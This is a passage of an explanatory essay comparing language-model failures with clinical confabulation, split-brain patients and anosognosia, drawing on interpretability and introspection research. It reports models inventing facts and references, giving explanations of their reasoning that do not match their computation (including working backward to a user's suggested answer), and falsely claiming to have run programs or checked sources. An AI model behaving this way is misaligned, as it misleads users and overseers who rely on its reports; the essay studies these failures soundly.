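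In June 2026, de Boer and colleagues, who include psychiatrists at the University of Groningen, also chose "confabulation" for language models. They kept "hallucination" for speech-to-text systems, which have a sound signal to misinterpret. They were more cautious than Smith and colleagues about what "confabulation" implies. In their comparison, patients and models show similar observable behaviour, since both fill gaps, aim at coherence and are sensitive to the wording of a question. But the mechanisms are "fundamentally different", because a patient has a damaged system for recalling and checking personal memories, while a language model predicts the next token. De Boer and colleagues also do not count it as confabulation when a model, like the student with the bad textbook, repeats a falsehood from its training text.

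Byrnes's case for the term "hallucination" doesn't really conflict with this, because it concerns only base models. A finished assistant answers questions, and a wrong answer looks more like a faulty memory than a faulty perception.

### Answers that are wrong and arbitrary

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives confabulation a narrower meaning that researchers can measure, which helps them distinguish a confabulating model from a misinformed one. In this sense, a model confabulates when its answer is both wrong and arbitrary, so that it changes with irrelevant details. The main such detail is the random choice of each token according to the model's probabilities, which can produce different answers to the same question. Asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib acts on, one model sometimes named the right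 variant and sometimes a similar wrong one.

Their method puts the same question to the model several times, ten in the main experiments, and then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model makes that judgement. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the French capital. Finally, the researchers measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. In the simplest version, if *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

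*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a little-known botanist was born. Four answers say Leeds, three York, two Hull and one Bath. The four groups contribute 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 1.28. Other results would give other values:

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten say Leeds, each in different words | 0 |
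| Nine say Leeds, one says York | 0.33 |
| Four Leeds, three York, two Hull, one Bath | 1.28 |
| Ten different towns | 2.30 |

Grouping matters most in the first row, where the model gave the same answer ten times in different words. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30 there, wrongly suggesting that the model was guessing.

The first row also shows that the method misses consistent errors. If the botanist was born in Bath and a popular website gives Leeds, the model may answer Leeds every time and score zero. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, because they regard a consistent error as a different fault with a similar symptom. The method can also raise false alarms. In one of their examples, the software treated answers that gave only the year of an event as different in meaning from answers that gave the exact date.

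Semantic entropy was tested on six open models and five sets of questions. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, it rated the correct one as more certain about 79 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 69 per cent, and asking the model how likely its own answer was to be true scored 70. These models are several generations old, and the scores may not hold for current ones. The result still suggests that variation among a model's answers can help show when it is likely to be wrong, even if each answer sounds certain.

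### Why training rewards a guess

If that information is available, models' failure to say that they don't know needs an explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes it to both stages of training.

Pre-training teaches a model what text usually looks like. If the training text never gives the botanist's date of birth, the model can still learn that a date follows the words "was born on" and that 31 February is impossible, but nothing in the text makes 9 March likelier than 10 March. A good predictor will spread its probability over many dates, and the software will draw one of them, which will almost certainly be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues on such statistical grounds that a model which predicts text well should be expected to invent some facts even under ideal conditions.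 Later training can reduce the inventions, but it makes the model's probabilities match the real frequencies somewhat less well.

Kalai and colleagues think invention persists through this later training because of how developers grade their models. Many benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compete, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right then expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. If the benchmark deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would be worth 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, and a model would gain by answering only when it was more than 50 per cent sure. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students facing a hard exam. They want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because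 a few extra tests for honesty would not outweigh the many others that reward bluffing.

On this account, inventing references is a trained habit with an understandable cause, so it is weak evidence of an alien mind. Its nearest human counterpart, though, may be a healthy student who knowingly bluffs.

### How close the likeness is

Confabulating patients and language models invent things in similar ways, but usually about different subjects. Both give fluent, plausible details with no sign of doubt, and both can build on their own inventions. Schnider reports that confabulating patients may later remember living through events that they had only talked about. A model's input includes the earlier text of a conversation, and *HalluHard* (2026), a test of longer conversations, measures how many of the wrong references in a first answer return in later ones. But patients mostly invent details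 of their own lives. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient, TA, who confabulated about his or her past, present situation and future, but not about impersonal facts. C also made few errors of general knowledge. A language model has no such personal past to lose, and it invents public things, such as a journal article or a piece of software.

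The patients' stories also tend to be less arbitrary than the model's. It would be odd for C or the psychiatrist to give ten different birthplaces for one botanist. C wavered between Nixon and Carter, but nearly everything he said belonged to the same period of his life, and the psychiatrist kept looking for her patients however often she failed to find them.

The conditions under which people and models invent things overlap only if we include healthy people. Confabulation as a lasting disorder follows brain damage, whereas the models in these studies were intact. Yet de Boer and colleagues note that eyewitnesses may "remember" broken glass after someone asks how fast the cars were going when they *smashed* into each other, and that a model asked to explain why vaccines cause autism is more likely to accept the false premise. Both people and models will also say that Moses took two animals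 of each kind onto the Ark, though it was Noah. These examples count against the revised claim that an intact human-like mind never fails bizarrely, but only for mild failures. A healthy librarian who had forgotten a reference would normally say so rather than invent an author, a journal and a page number.

De Boer and colleagues seem right that the two mechanisms have little in common in detail. Schnider's filter decides whether a memory belongs to the present, whereas a model asked for a reference has to determine whether it has the information at all. The patient has also lost a check that once worked. The same paper's claim that language models have no awareness of whether their output is true is harder to reconcile with the results on semantic entropy, which suggest that models have some signal of this but make too little use of it in ordinary answering. The two cases are therefore loosely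 alike, in that both involve plausible material that a check fails to stop. Imitation is not much of a confound here because, by the statistical argument, even a model that had never read about Korsakoff's syndrome would invent facts.

The best evidence on treating confabulation in patients is a small trial by Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), reported in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*. In nine sessions over three weeks, ten patients learned words, pictures and news items and then tried to recall them. The therapist corrected every error, showed them the original material again, and told them that not answering is better than guessing. Their average number of confabulations on a test fell from 30.0 to 8.1, while the average for ten patients on a waiting list rose from 29.9 to 35.5.

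The instruction about guessing is almost exactly the one that Kalai and colleagues want models to learn from benchmarks, but models can't benefit from it in the way the patients did. The patients left fewer questions unanswered after treatment (22.3, down from 26.3), while their correct answers rose from 22.0 to 42.6, so they were evidently recalling things that they had previously got wrong. A model that never learned the botanist's birthplace cannot recall it by taking more care. It can decline to answer, as GPT-5.4-mini often did, or search for the fact in an outside source.

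De Boer and colleagues suggest another parallel, between dopamine and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Schnider and his colleagues gave healthy volunteers a hard version of the picture test, and the volunteers made more false claims after taking a drug that the brain turns into dopamine than after taking one that blocks dopamine. Lowering a model's temperature likewise keeps it to its most likely words. That can remove some errors, but if the model has not learned the answer, it will give Leeds every time, and the variation between answers that would have revealed the invention will disappear.

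## Split-brain patients and models that misexplain their own behaviour

People with sound memories can also confabulate, inventing reasons for their actions rather than past events. The best-known cases are split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Some promptly give sensible reasons for actions whose real cause they do not know. Language models do something similar when a user asks how they reached an answer. Experimenters can often establish the true cause independently, by supplying it to the patient or tracing the model's computation, so false explanations are easier to compare between patients and models than false memories.

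### The operation and the visual-field method

Surgeons cut the corpus callosum as a last resort in severe epilepsy, so that seizures cannot easily spread from one hemisphere to the other. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016), in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, call the patients "strangely normal" afterwards. They hold conversations, move in a coordinated way and keep their friends, and many have jobs. They report feeling no different.

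Michael Gazzaniga, who began studying such patients in the early 1960s, helped to develop a method that makes the effects visible. It relies on the fact that whatever lies to the left of the point a person is looking at goes to the right hemisphere, and whatever lies to the right goes to the left hemisphere. In daily life the eyes move constantly, so both hemispheres soon receive everything. In the laboratory, the patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen while a picture or word appears on one side for a fraction of a second, too briefly for the eyes to turn towards it, so only one hemisphere receives it.

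In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand. When a word flashes on the left, a split-brain patient will therefore usually say that nothing appeared, but their left hand can often pick out the object the word names.

The silent right hemisphere can do much more than that. In 1977, Joseph LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Gazzaniga showed questions to the right hemisphere of a patient known as P.S., who answered by arranging Scrabble tiles. Asked who he was, he spelled PAUL, his name. Asked what job he wanted, he spelled AUTOMOBILE RACE, although he regularly said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman. These differences were not always stable. When P.S. rated twelve words from good to bad with each hemisphere, the ratings for six words differed by at least four points on a seven-point scale. In a second test, which asked how much he liked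 each word, the hemispheres agreed on 12 of 16.

### The chicken, the shovel and the interpreter

In the most famous experiment, from the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed P.S. two pictures at once. A chicken's claw on the right of the screen reached only his left hemisphere, and a snow scene on the left reached only his right hemisphere. P.S. then looked at a row of cards, all in plain view, and pointed with each hand to the card that went best with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which matched the claw, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which matched the snow.

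The researchers then asked him why he had chosen those cards. P.S. could speak only with his left hemisphere, which had information about the claw and where both hands were pointing, but not about the snow. He replied, with no sign of guessing, that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Marinsek and Gazzaniga give similar cases. A patient whose right hemisphere had received the command to stand up stood and, when the experimenters asked why, said he was thirsty and wanted a drink. Another received the word "smile" in the right hemisphere and "face" in the left, drew a smiling face, and explained it by asking who wanted a sad face around. Patient L.B. gave three pictures in a row a thumbs-down in a test of his right hemisphere. When the experimenter asked about the third, he said, "Guess I'm antisocial."

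Gazzaniga attributes these replies to an *interpreter*, a process in the left hemisphere that produces causal explanations for whatever the person does or feels. He thinks everyone has one, and that surgery leaves it working but cuts off some of the information it needs. This distinguishes split-brain patients from people who confabulate about their past. The main theories of memory confabulation all include the loss of a check on memory, but as far as anyone knows, P.S. had lost no check on his explanations.

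The famous replies come from a handful of patients, and researchers retold them because they were striking. They show that patients sometimes confabulate reasons, but not how often they say "I don't know" instead. A direct "why?" from an experimenter also puts some pressure on anyone to answer. Gazzaniga's account predicts that healthy people will also invent reasons whenever they cannot access the real cause of their behaviour, and researchers can test this on larger numbers of people.

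### Whether the operation divides the mind

Marinsek and Gazzaniga hold that each hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness after the operation. Pinto, Neville and colleagues challenged this in *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. The patients could report that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and roughly where, about equally well whether they answered aloud or with either hand. They also recognised objects better than chance on both sides, but they could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception but leaves a single conscious person.

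Gazzaniga and others have replied that the hemispheres can cue each other through the body, for example by a slight movement that both can sense. Some signals may also cross by pathways below the cortex, which the surgeon leaves intact. *Full Interhemispheric Integration Sustained by a Fraction of Posterior Callosal Fibers* (Santander and colleagues, 2025) suggests that very little connection is enough to keep activity in the two hemispheres coordinated. In scans after the operation, patients who still had about a centimetre of fibres at the back showed coordination much like that of healthy people, while a complete cut disrupted it.

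The interpreter account does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because it requires only that the patient, when speaking, does not know the relevant cause on a given occasion. That could be true of P.S. whether he had one stream of consciousness or two. But the textbook patient with two completely separate hemispheres is a simplification, and writers who compare a language model with "a split brain" usually have that simplification in mind.

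### Healthy people who defend choices they did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested people with intact brains in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the volunteer to explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter hid a second card behind each photograph and used sleight of hand to give the volunteer the face they had just rejected.

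The volunteers noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Including cases in which people said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the total to no more than about a quarter. Most of the rest gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some praised a feature, such as earrings, that only the face in their hand had, so it could not have been their reason. Independent raters found no clear difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the explanations given on swapped trials and those given on ordinary ones. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

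The card-trick experiment is better evidence than the split-brain cases that an intact human-like mind can fail bizarrely in nearly normal circumstances. The volunteers were healthy, and only the card trick made the situation odd. But the stakes were low and the volunteers did not know the women, so the result does not show that they would miss a swap involving someone they knew well, such as a spouse.

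*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) suggests where such reasons come from. Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by applying common beliefs about why anyone would do such a thing, without inspecting their own thought processes.

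### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They split the model's activity into *features*, patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6, and mapped how the features influenced one another. The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, and relied on what was in effect a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

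When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

The researchers had reason to trust their own account over the model's, because they could interfere with the calculation. The same last-digit feature, for "6 plus 9", was active when the model had to predict the year of volume 36 in a reference to the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

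Training adjusted the model's weights in whatever way made its sums correct, and the model learned to explain sums by predicting the explanations that people write. Nothing in training required its explanations to match its method. The false explanation is therefore an imitation. This may strengthen the comparison with people, although imitation would usually weaken it. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a shopper who says she chose one of several identical pairs of stockings for its quality is also repeating a standard explanation that she learned from others.

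In another of the team's examples, which is closer to rationalisation, they asked the model for a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out without a calculator, and mentioned that the user had got 4. The model's written steps led to 4. Its internal activity showed that it had started from the user's 4 and chosen 0.8 as the cosine because the last step, multiplying by 5, would then give 4. A different suggested answer produced different steps. But when the problem needed only the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root as it had written. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore sometimes accurate, but readers cannot tell when from the text alone.

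### What a model can put into words

These examples raise the question of whether some of what happens inside a model is available for it to report and some is not. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published a method for finding out, which they applied mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ they computed

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[ ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> ].

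Here *h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> is the activity at layer ℓ for the token at position *t*, and *h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> is the activity in the last layer at that position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the earlier activity shifts the later activity. E is the average over positions and over a thousand sample texts. Combining *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> with the model's last step, which converts activity into a score for each token, gives every token its own direction in layer ℓ. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely to use the token, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves what the model is generally ready to output.

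Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and Gurnee and colleagues usually count up to 25. They use the term *J-space* for the activity that small combinations of these directions can express. The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity at any layer, but what the model reports depends heavily on it. In one experiment, they told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the internal representations of the chosen sport and another sport into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 or 7 per cent, and the rest. They then swapped one part at a time. Swapping the J-space part moved the new sport into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

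The most striking result for a comparison with P.S. comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage, and then gave it different tasks.

| Task after reading a Spanish passage | Without the exchange | With the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
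| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |

The model labels the passage French but keeps writing in Spanish. As with the patient who stood up, its behaviour and its description of that behaviour rely on different information. In both cases, the experimenter caused the split deliberately.

Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the method, wrote a commentary on it, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They group Gazzaniga's findings, choice blindness and the model's addition as cases in which an explanation of one's own thinking differs from the thinking itself. They note that people can observe mainly their slow, step-by-step reasoning. Haiku's addition is fast and parallel, so by this standard a person could not report such a process either.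 They add that the evidence for such a split in the J-space is still thin.

They also list differences from a brain. The J-space consists of directions within the same units that carry everything else, so it has no cells or fibres of its own for a surgeon to cut. Information in the brain's workspace circulates in loops that keep it active, whereas a transformer passes its activity through the layers once for each token.

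Whether a piece of information enters the J-space depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked only for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the concept "adjective" did not appear in the J-space. It did appear when they asked beforehand what part of speech would come next. A model asked to explain itself afterwards may therefore be unable to report something it could have reported if asked earlier. But the method for reading the J-space recognises only concepts that the model can write as a single token, so a concept that seems to be missing may be present but take several tokens to write.

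### Planted thoughts and planted words

A correct self-report proves little by itself, because the model could be imitating its training text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first released in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic uses steering to add a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's internal activity. He then asks whether the model notices an injected thought. Since he chose the concept, a right answer cannot come from the training text alone.

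Lindsey requires a model's report to be correct, to change if the internal state changes, and not to be worked out from the model's own earlier output. The model should also recognise the state as a thought rather than just blurt out the word, although he has only indirect evidence for this. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, passed about 20 per cent of the time when he injected the concept at the right layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the rest of a successful report, such as a remark that the thought felt unnaturally intense, may be invented.

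Another of his experiments closely resembles choice blindness. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, and on the next turn the model said it was an accident. He then repeated the test, but also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the word appeared. This time Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own and said it was intentional.

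Most of Johansson and Hall's volunteers accepted the swapped face, whereas the model rejected the planted word until Lindsey also planted a matching intention. In this example, the model's answer about whether it had meant to say "bread" apparently depended on a record of its earlier activity. The volunteers had glanced at two similar strangers and may have remembered them only faintly, so the results do not mean that models know their own intentions better than people do. They do count against the view that a model's statements about itself are always made up.

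Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found limits to this ability when they repeated the injected-thought test on large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify it, and they then tended to name a common, concrete thing, such as an apple. This is much like Gazzaniga's account of P.S., who could see that his left hand was pointing at a shovel and supplied a likely reason.

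In *Latent Introspection*, the model denied that anyone had injected a concept, although activity in its middle layers clearly registered the injection before the signal faded in the last few layers. This recalls the split-brain patient who says that no word appeared while the left hand picks out the correct object. But the patient's nerve fibres have been cut, whereas the model's signal only fades and can be strengthened. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with only 0.6 per cent more false alarms.

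*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports that models detect injections best when speaking as the trained assistant, which suggests that much of the ability comes from post-training. In the paper's tests, the models never reported an injection when there had been none. No one has shown that a split-brain patient can acquire an equivalent ability through further training.

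### The "computational split-brain syndrome"

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) borrows the term "split-brain" for a different failure, in which models can explain a procedure but fail to apply it. Asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the correct result is −0.79. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the same mistake and defended it by appealing to software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet both models could explain that decimals are compared by lining up the decimal points and comparing digit by digit from the left. Sonnet 4 even compared this same pair correctly when using it as a teaching example.

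Zhang argues that the failure results from how language models are built and trained. A model represents each token by an average over the contexts in which it appeared during training, so its representation of "9.11" mixes quantities with dates and version numbers. Its feed-forward layers can only approximate exact arithmetic. Pre-training treats both instructions and worked answers as text to predict, so no step in training ensures that a model follows the instructions it can state. Zhang calls the result a *computational split-brain syndrome*, with separate pathways for stating a rule and for carrying it out.

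The split-brain name does not fit Zhang's cases very well. P.S.'s left hand made a good choice and his spoken explanation was wrong, whereas in Zhang's cases the explanation is right and the performance is wrong. They are more like the patients with frontal damage who can say what they ought to do and then do something else. The addition example fits better, because Haiku correctly answered 95 and then gave a wrong account of how it got there.

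It is also unclear whether anything has been disconnected. A disconnection leaves both abilities intact, whereas a weak skill can fail on its own, even in someone who can describe it correctly. Children learning decimals often think that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 because 11 is larger than 9, and some of them can also recite the rule. Their habit with whole numbers is stronger than the newly learned rule, which explains the error without a severed pathway.

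Sonnet 4's correct teaching example is the best evidence for Zhang's explanation, because it shows that the model could apply the rule to these numbers but did not when asked directly. But a weak skill often depends on the setting too. Working through an example step by step prompts each stage of the method, while a direct question makes a quick answer more likely. Telling the two explanations apart would take an experiment in which the model writes out the rule before answering. This should help a good deal if the skill is only weak, but very little if the pathways are separate.

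Zhang's own sources point to the second result. One proves that a transformer of fixed depth can solve a much larger class of problems if it is allowed to write down intermediate steps, such as turning 23 × 17 into 230 + 161. Zhang considers writing out steps a workaround that does not cure the defect, but the same could be said of a person who needs paper for long multiplication.

Zhang's examples cannot show whether the newest models still fail. Newer models have replaced both Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and the analysis deliberately leaves out tools and written reasoning, which people now use routinely. Zhang predicts that the syndrome will persist across models and sizes until designers change the architecture. New pairs of decimals, with and without written working, would test this better than 9.9 and 9.11, which people have discussed so widely that later models may have learned the answer.

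### Two hands, and two answers

In some split-brain patients, the two halves of the body work against each other. One of the first people to have the operation, described in a 1940 report, said she would find herself opening a door with her right hand while pushing it shut with her left, and "putting my dress on with the right and pulling it off with the left". Marinsek and Gazzaniga point out that she blamed the muscles of her left side. Such patients often say they cannot control the left hand, but they do not say a second mind is controlling it.

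Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a failure that sounds similar. During training, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It reached the equation −½*S* = −12, from which *S* = 24, but gave the answer as 48. It repeatedly corrected the error and then wrote 48 again, sometimes remarking on the mistake in capital letters. It wrote "I think a demon has possessed me," and later that its fingers were possessed. It finally derived 24 correctly but entered 48 as its answer.

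Anthropic calls this *answer thrashing* and found that it often arose where the training data contained a mistake. Here, an incorrect label meant that training rewarded the model for answering 48. Researchers traced the 48 to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model was reading the problem. The model had memorised the wrong answer, but its reasoning kept producing the right one. Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed behaviour when people used the model in ordinary trials, and does not expect it to be common outside training.

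The conflict is real in the sense that two traceable influences push towards different answers. The model's description of a demon possessing its fingers is probably borrowed, since a model has no fingers and English prose contains a great deal about possession and typing errors. The patients instead blame their muscles. Anthropic found that a feature connected with panic was active during thrashing, but it was also active in many long stretches of reasoning where the model expressed no distress, so it isn't a specific sign of such a conflict.

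When Anthropic later interviewed the model, one copy described thrashing as something external to its reasoning overriding its computation. This is a fair summary of the findings, but Anthropic had shown some of the copies it interviewed drafts of the system card or the document that sets out the model's intended character, so the account may not have come from introspection.

The Stroop test, which psychologists give to healthy people, is a closer human parallel to the model's error than the split-brain patient's two hands. When the word *red* appears in green ink, people asked to name the ink colour hesitate, and sometimes say "red", because reading is such a well-practised habit. The model's "48" similarly came from a memorised answer, whereas the patient's left hand is controlled by an entire hemisphere with its own perceptions and preferences, such as the one it expressed by spelling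 out AUTOMOBILE RACE. But healthy people don't repeat the same slip a dozen times while protesting about it, so the model's behaviour is stranger than its cause would suggest.

### Applying the four tests

In behaviour, the model that misdescribes its addition matches split-brain patients and healthy volunteers well, since all of them give a fluent, conventional reason with no sign of doubt. The conflict over 24 and 48 is a looser match for split-brain patients' two hands, and the decimal failures match a different kind of patient.

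Healthy volunteers are a closer comparison for Haiku than split-brain patients, because neither Haiku nor the volunteers who defended the wrong photograph had been damaged. In all these cases, someone asks the speaker to explain behaviour whose cause the speaker cannot access. Surgery can create this situation, and so can a card trick or a calculation that runs too fast to observe. Answer thrashing has a narrower trigger, because it requires training that has rewarded a wrong answer.

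A shared mechanism is plausible only at a general level. Gazzaniga's interpreter and the model both supply a likely cause without access to the real one, and both may draw on what people usually say. However, researchers have not found a part of any language model that corresponds to the interpreter. The J-space experiments show that a model's reports depend on a limited portion of its activity, but they do not show how it composes a false explanation.

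If the speaker misexplains its behaviour because it lacks access, giving it access should correct the explanations, and researchers can try this with models. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model learned to detect and name injected concepts, including ones absent from its training. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and the improvement largely disappeared when they removed the new contents from the J-space. So what this model was ready to say about its conduct helped determine how it behaved.

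In patients, the closest thing to such a remedy is prevention. The scans by Santander and colleagues suggest that a surgeon who spares a centimetre of fibres may preserve most of the exchange between the hemispheres. The conflict between the hands usually fades in the months after the operation without special treatment. Answer thrashing will not fade while the model's weights stay fixed, and treating it requires a correction to the training data.

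## Denial of paralysis or blindness and models that misreport what they did

P.S. could see that his left hand had chosen the shovel, but he was wrong about why. Some stroke patients are wrong about whether a hand moved at all. They say that a completely paralysed arm works normally and has just made the movement a doctor asked for. Language models give a similar false report when they say they have run a program or checked a source but have not.

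### Patients who do not acknowledge a deficit

In the early twentieth century, the neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word *anosognosia*, from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge", for patients who seemed unaware that one side of their body was paralysed. Neurologists now use it for unawareness or denial of many deficits after brain damage. As Gainotti (2026) recounts in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia*, Babinski noticed that the damage was usually in the right hemisphere. He also thought that some patients might be unaware of the paralysis while others were protecting themselves from knowing about it. Neurologists still disagree about this.

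The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran described asking a woman with a paralysed left arm to clap. She moved her right hand to the middle of her body, as if to meet her left hand. When he asked whether she was clapping, she said that she was.

Someone in psychological denial, such as a patient who refuses to discuss a cancer diagnosis, has received the bad news and avoids it. In anosognosia, the patient may never have registered the deficit. This unawareness is often followed by confabulation, which explains away evidence of the deficit. If a doctor points out that a paralyzed arm did not move, the patient may say that it is tired or sore.

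The unawareness can be narrow. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (2025) notes that patients may deny the paralysis in words while behaving as if they knew about it. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes a test that uses pairs of drawings, one showing a task that needs one hand, such as combing hair, and the other a task that needs two, such as folding a sheet of paper. Patients judged the complexity of the actions as well as healthy people did, but misjudged how hard the tasks would be for themselves.

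In Anton's syndrome, damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain leaves the patient blind, but the patient claims to see. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, report an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, denied that she was blind and gave invented accounts of her surroundings. Ferreira, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke*, describe a 61-year-old man who recognised objects only by touch, but said he could see and wrongly described what his doctors held up. Blindness alone does not produce the syndrome. The 57-year-old patient in *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* could only tell light from dark after his first stroke and did not deny it, but began to deny his blindness after another stroke five years later.

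Estimates of how many stroke patients deny a paralysis vary widely. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a 2026 review, reports denial in 10 to 18 per cent of patients with weakness on one side soon after the stroke. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* cites ranges of 20 to 44 and 33 to 58 per cent. Timing explains part of the variation, because many patients regain awareness quickly. A 2010 study by Vocat and colleagues followed patients with right-hemisphere strokes and found anosognosia in 32 per cent after three days, 18 per cent after a week and 5 per cent after six months.

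### How an intended movement can pass for a real one

When a healthy person reaches for a cup, the brain plans the movement and predicts how it will feel. It then compares the prediction with signals from the muscles, skin and eyes, and a mismatch alerts the person that something has gone wrong. According to the most influential account of anosognosia, the brain still plans and predicts but no longer makes this comparison properly. Nothing contradicts the prediction, so it seems to the patient that the intended movement happened.

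Fotopoulou and colleagues tested this in a small 2008 study of four patients who denied their paralysis and four who acknowledged it. They gave each patient a lifelike rubber left hand, which sometimes moved and sometimes stayed still, and asked whether it had moved. In some trials the patient was supposed to raise the hand, and in others the patient expected the experimenter to raise it or expected no movement. The patients who denied their paralysis were more likely than the others to say that a motionless hand had moved, but mainly when they had intended to move it. They could therefore see well enough to tell when the hand was still, but their intention overrode what they saw.

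*Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* describes evidence that patients with anosognosia still plan movements of the paralysed hand. When healthy people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bulge into ovals because the two movement plans interfere. When researchers asked patients with anosognosia to draw lines with the good hand and circles with the paralysed one, their lines also bulged. Patients who knew they were paralysed did not show the effect. The denial is therefore hard to explain as only a manner of speaking, since patients are unlikely to think of bending their lines to support a false claim.

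Denial of paralysis probably results from damage to several brain systems rather than a single region. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) studied 174 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, some with anosognosia and some without. They compared each patient's lesion with maps of the long nerve pathways in healthy brains to estimate which pathways the stroke had cut. The denial involved disconnections in three systems: a loop that prepares movements, the limbic system (which is important for emotion and memory), and a network that directs attention to unexpected events. In *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020) used a similar method to compare patients who denied their weakness with 35 who did not. They suggest the syndrome may be a disorder of updating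 beliefs or of processing information about oneself and one's body. Both studies inferred the disconnections from maps of other people's brains and did not measure them in the patients. The cause of Anton's syndrome is even less certain, although *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* suggests that damage to the connections of the parietal lobe may be responsible.

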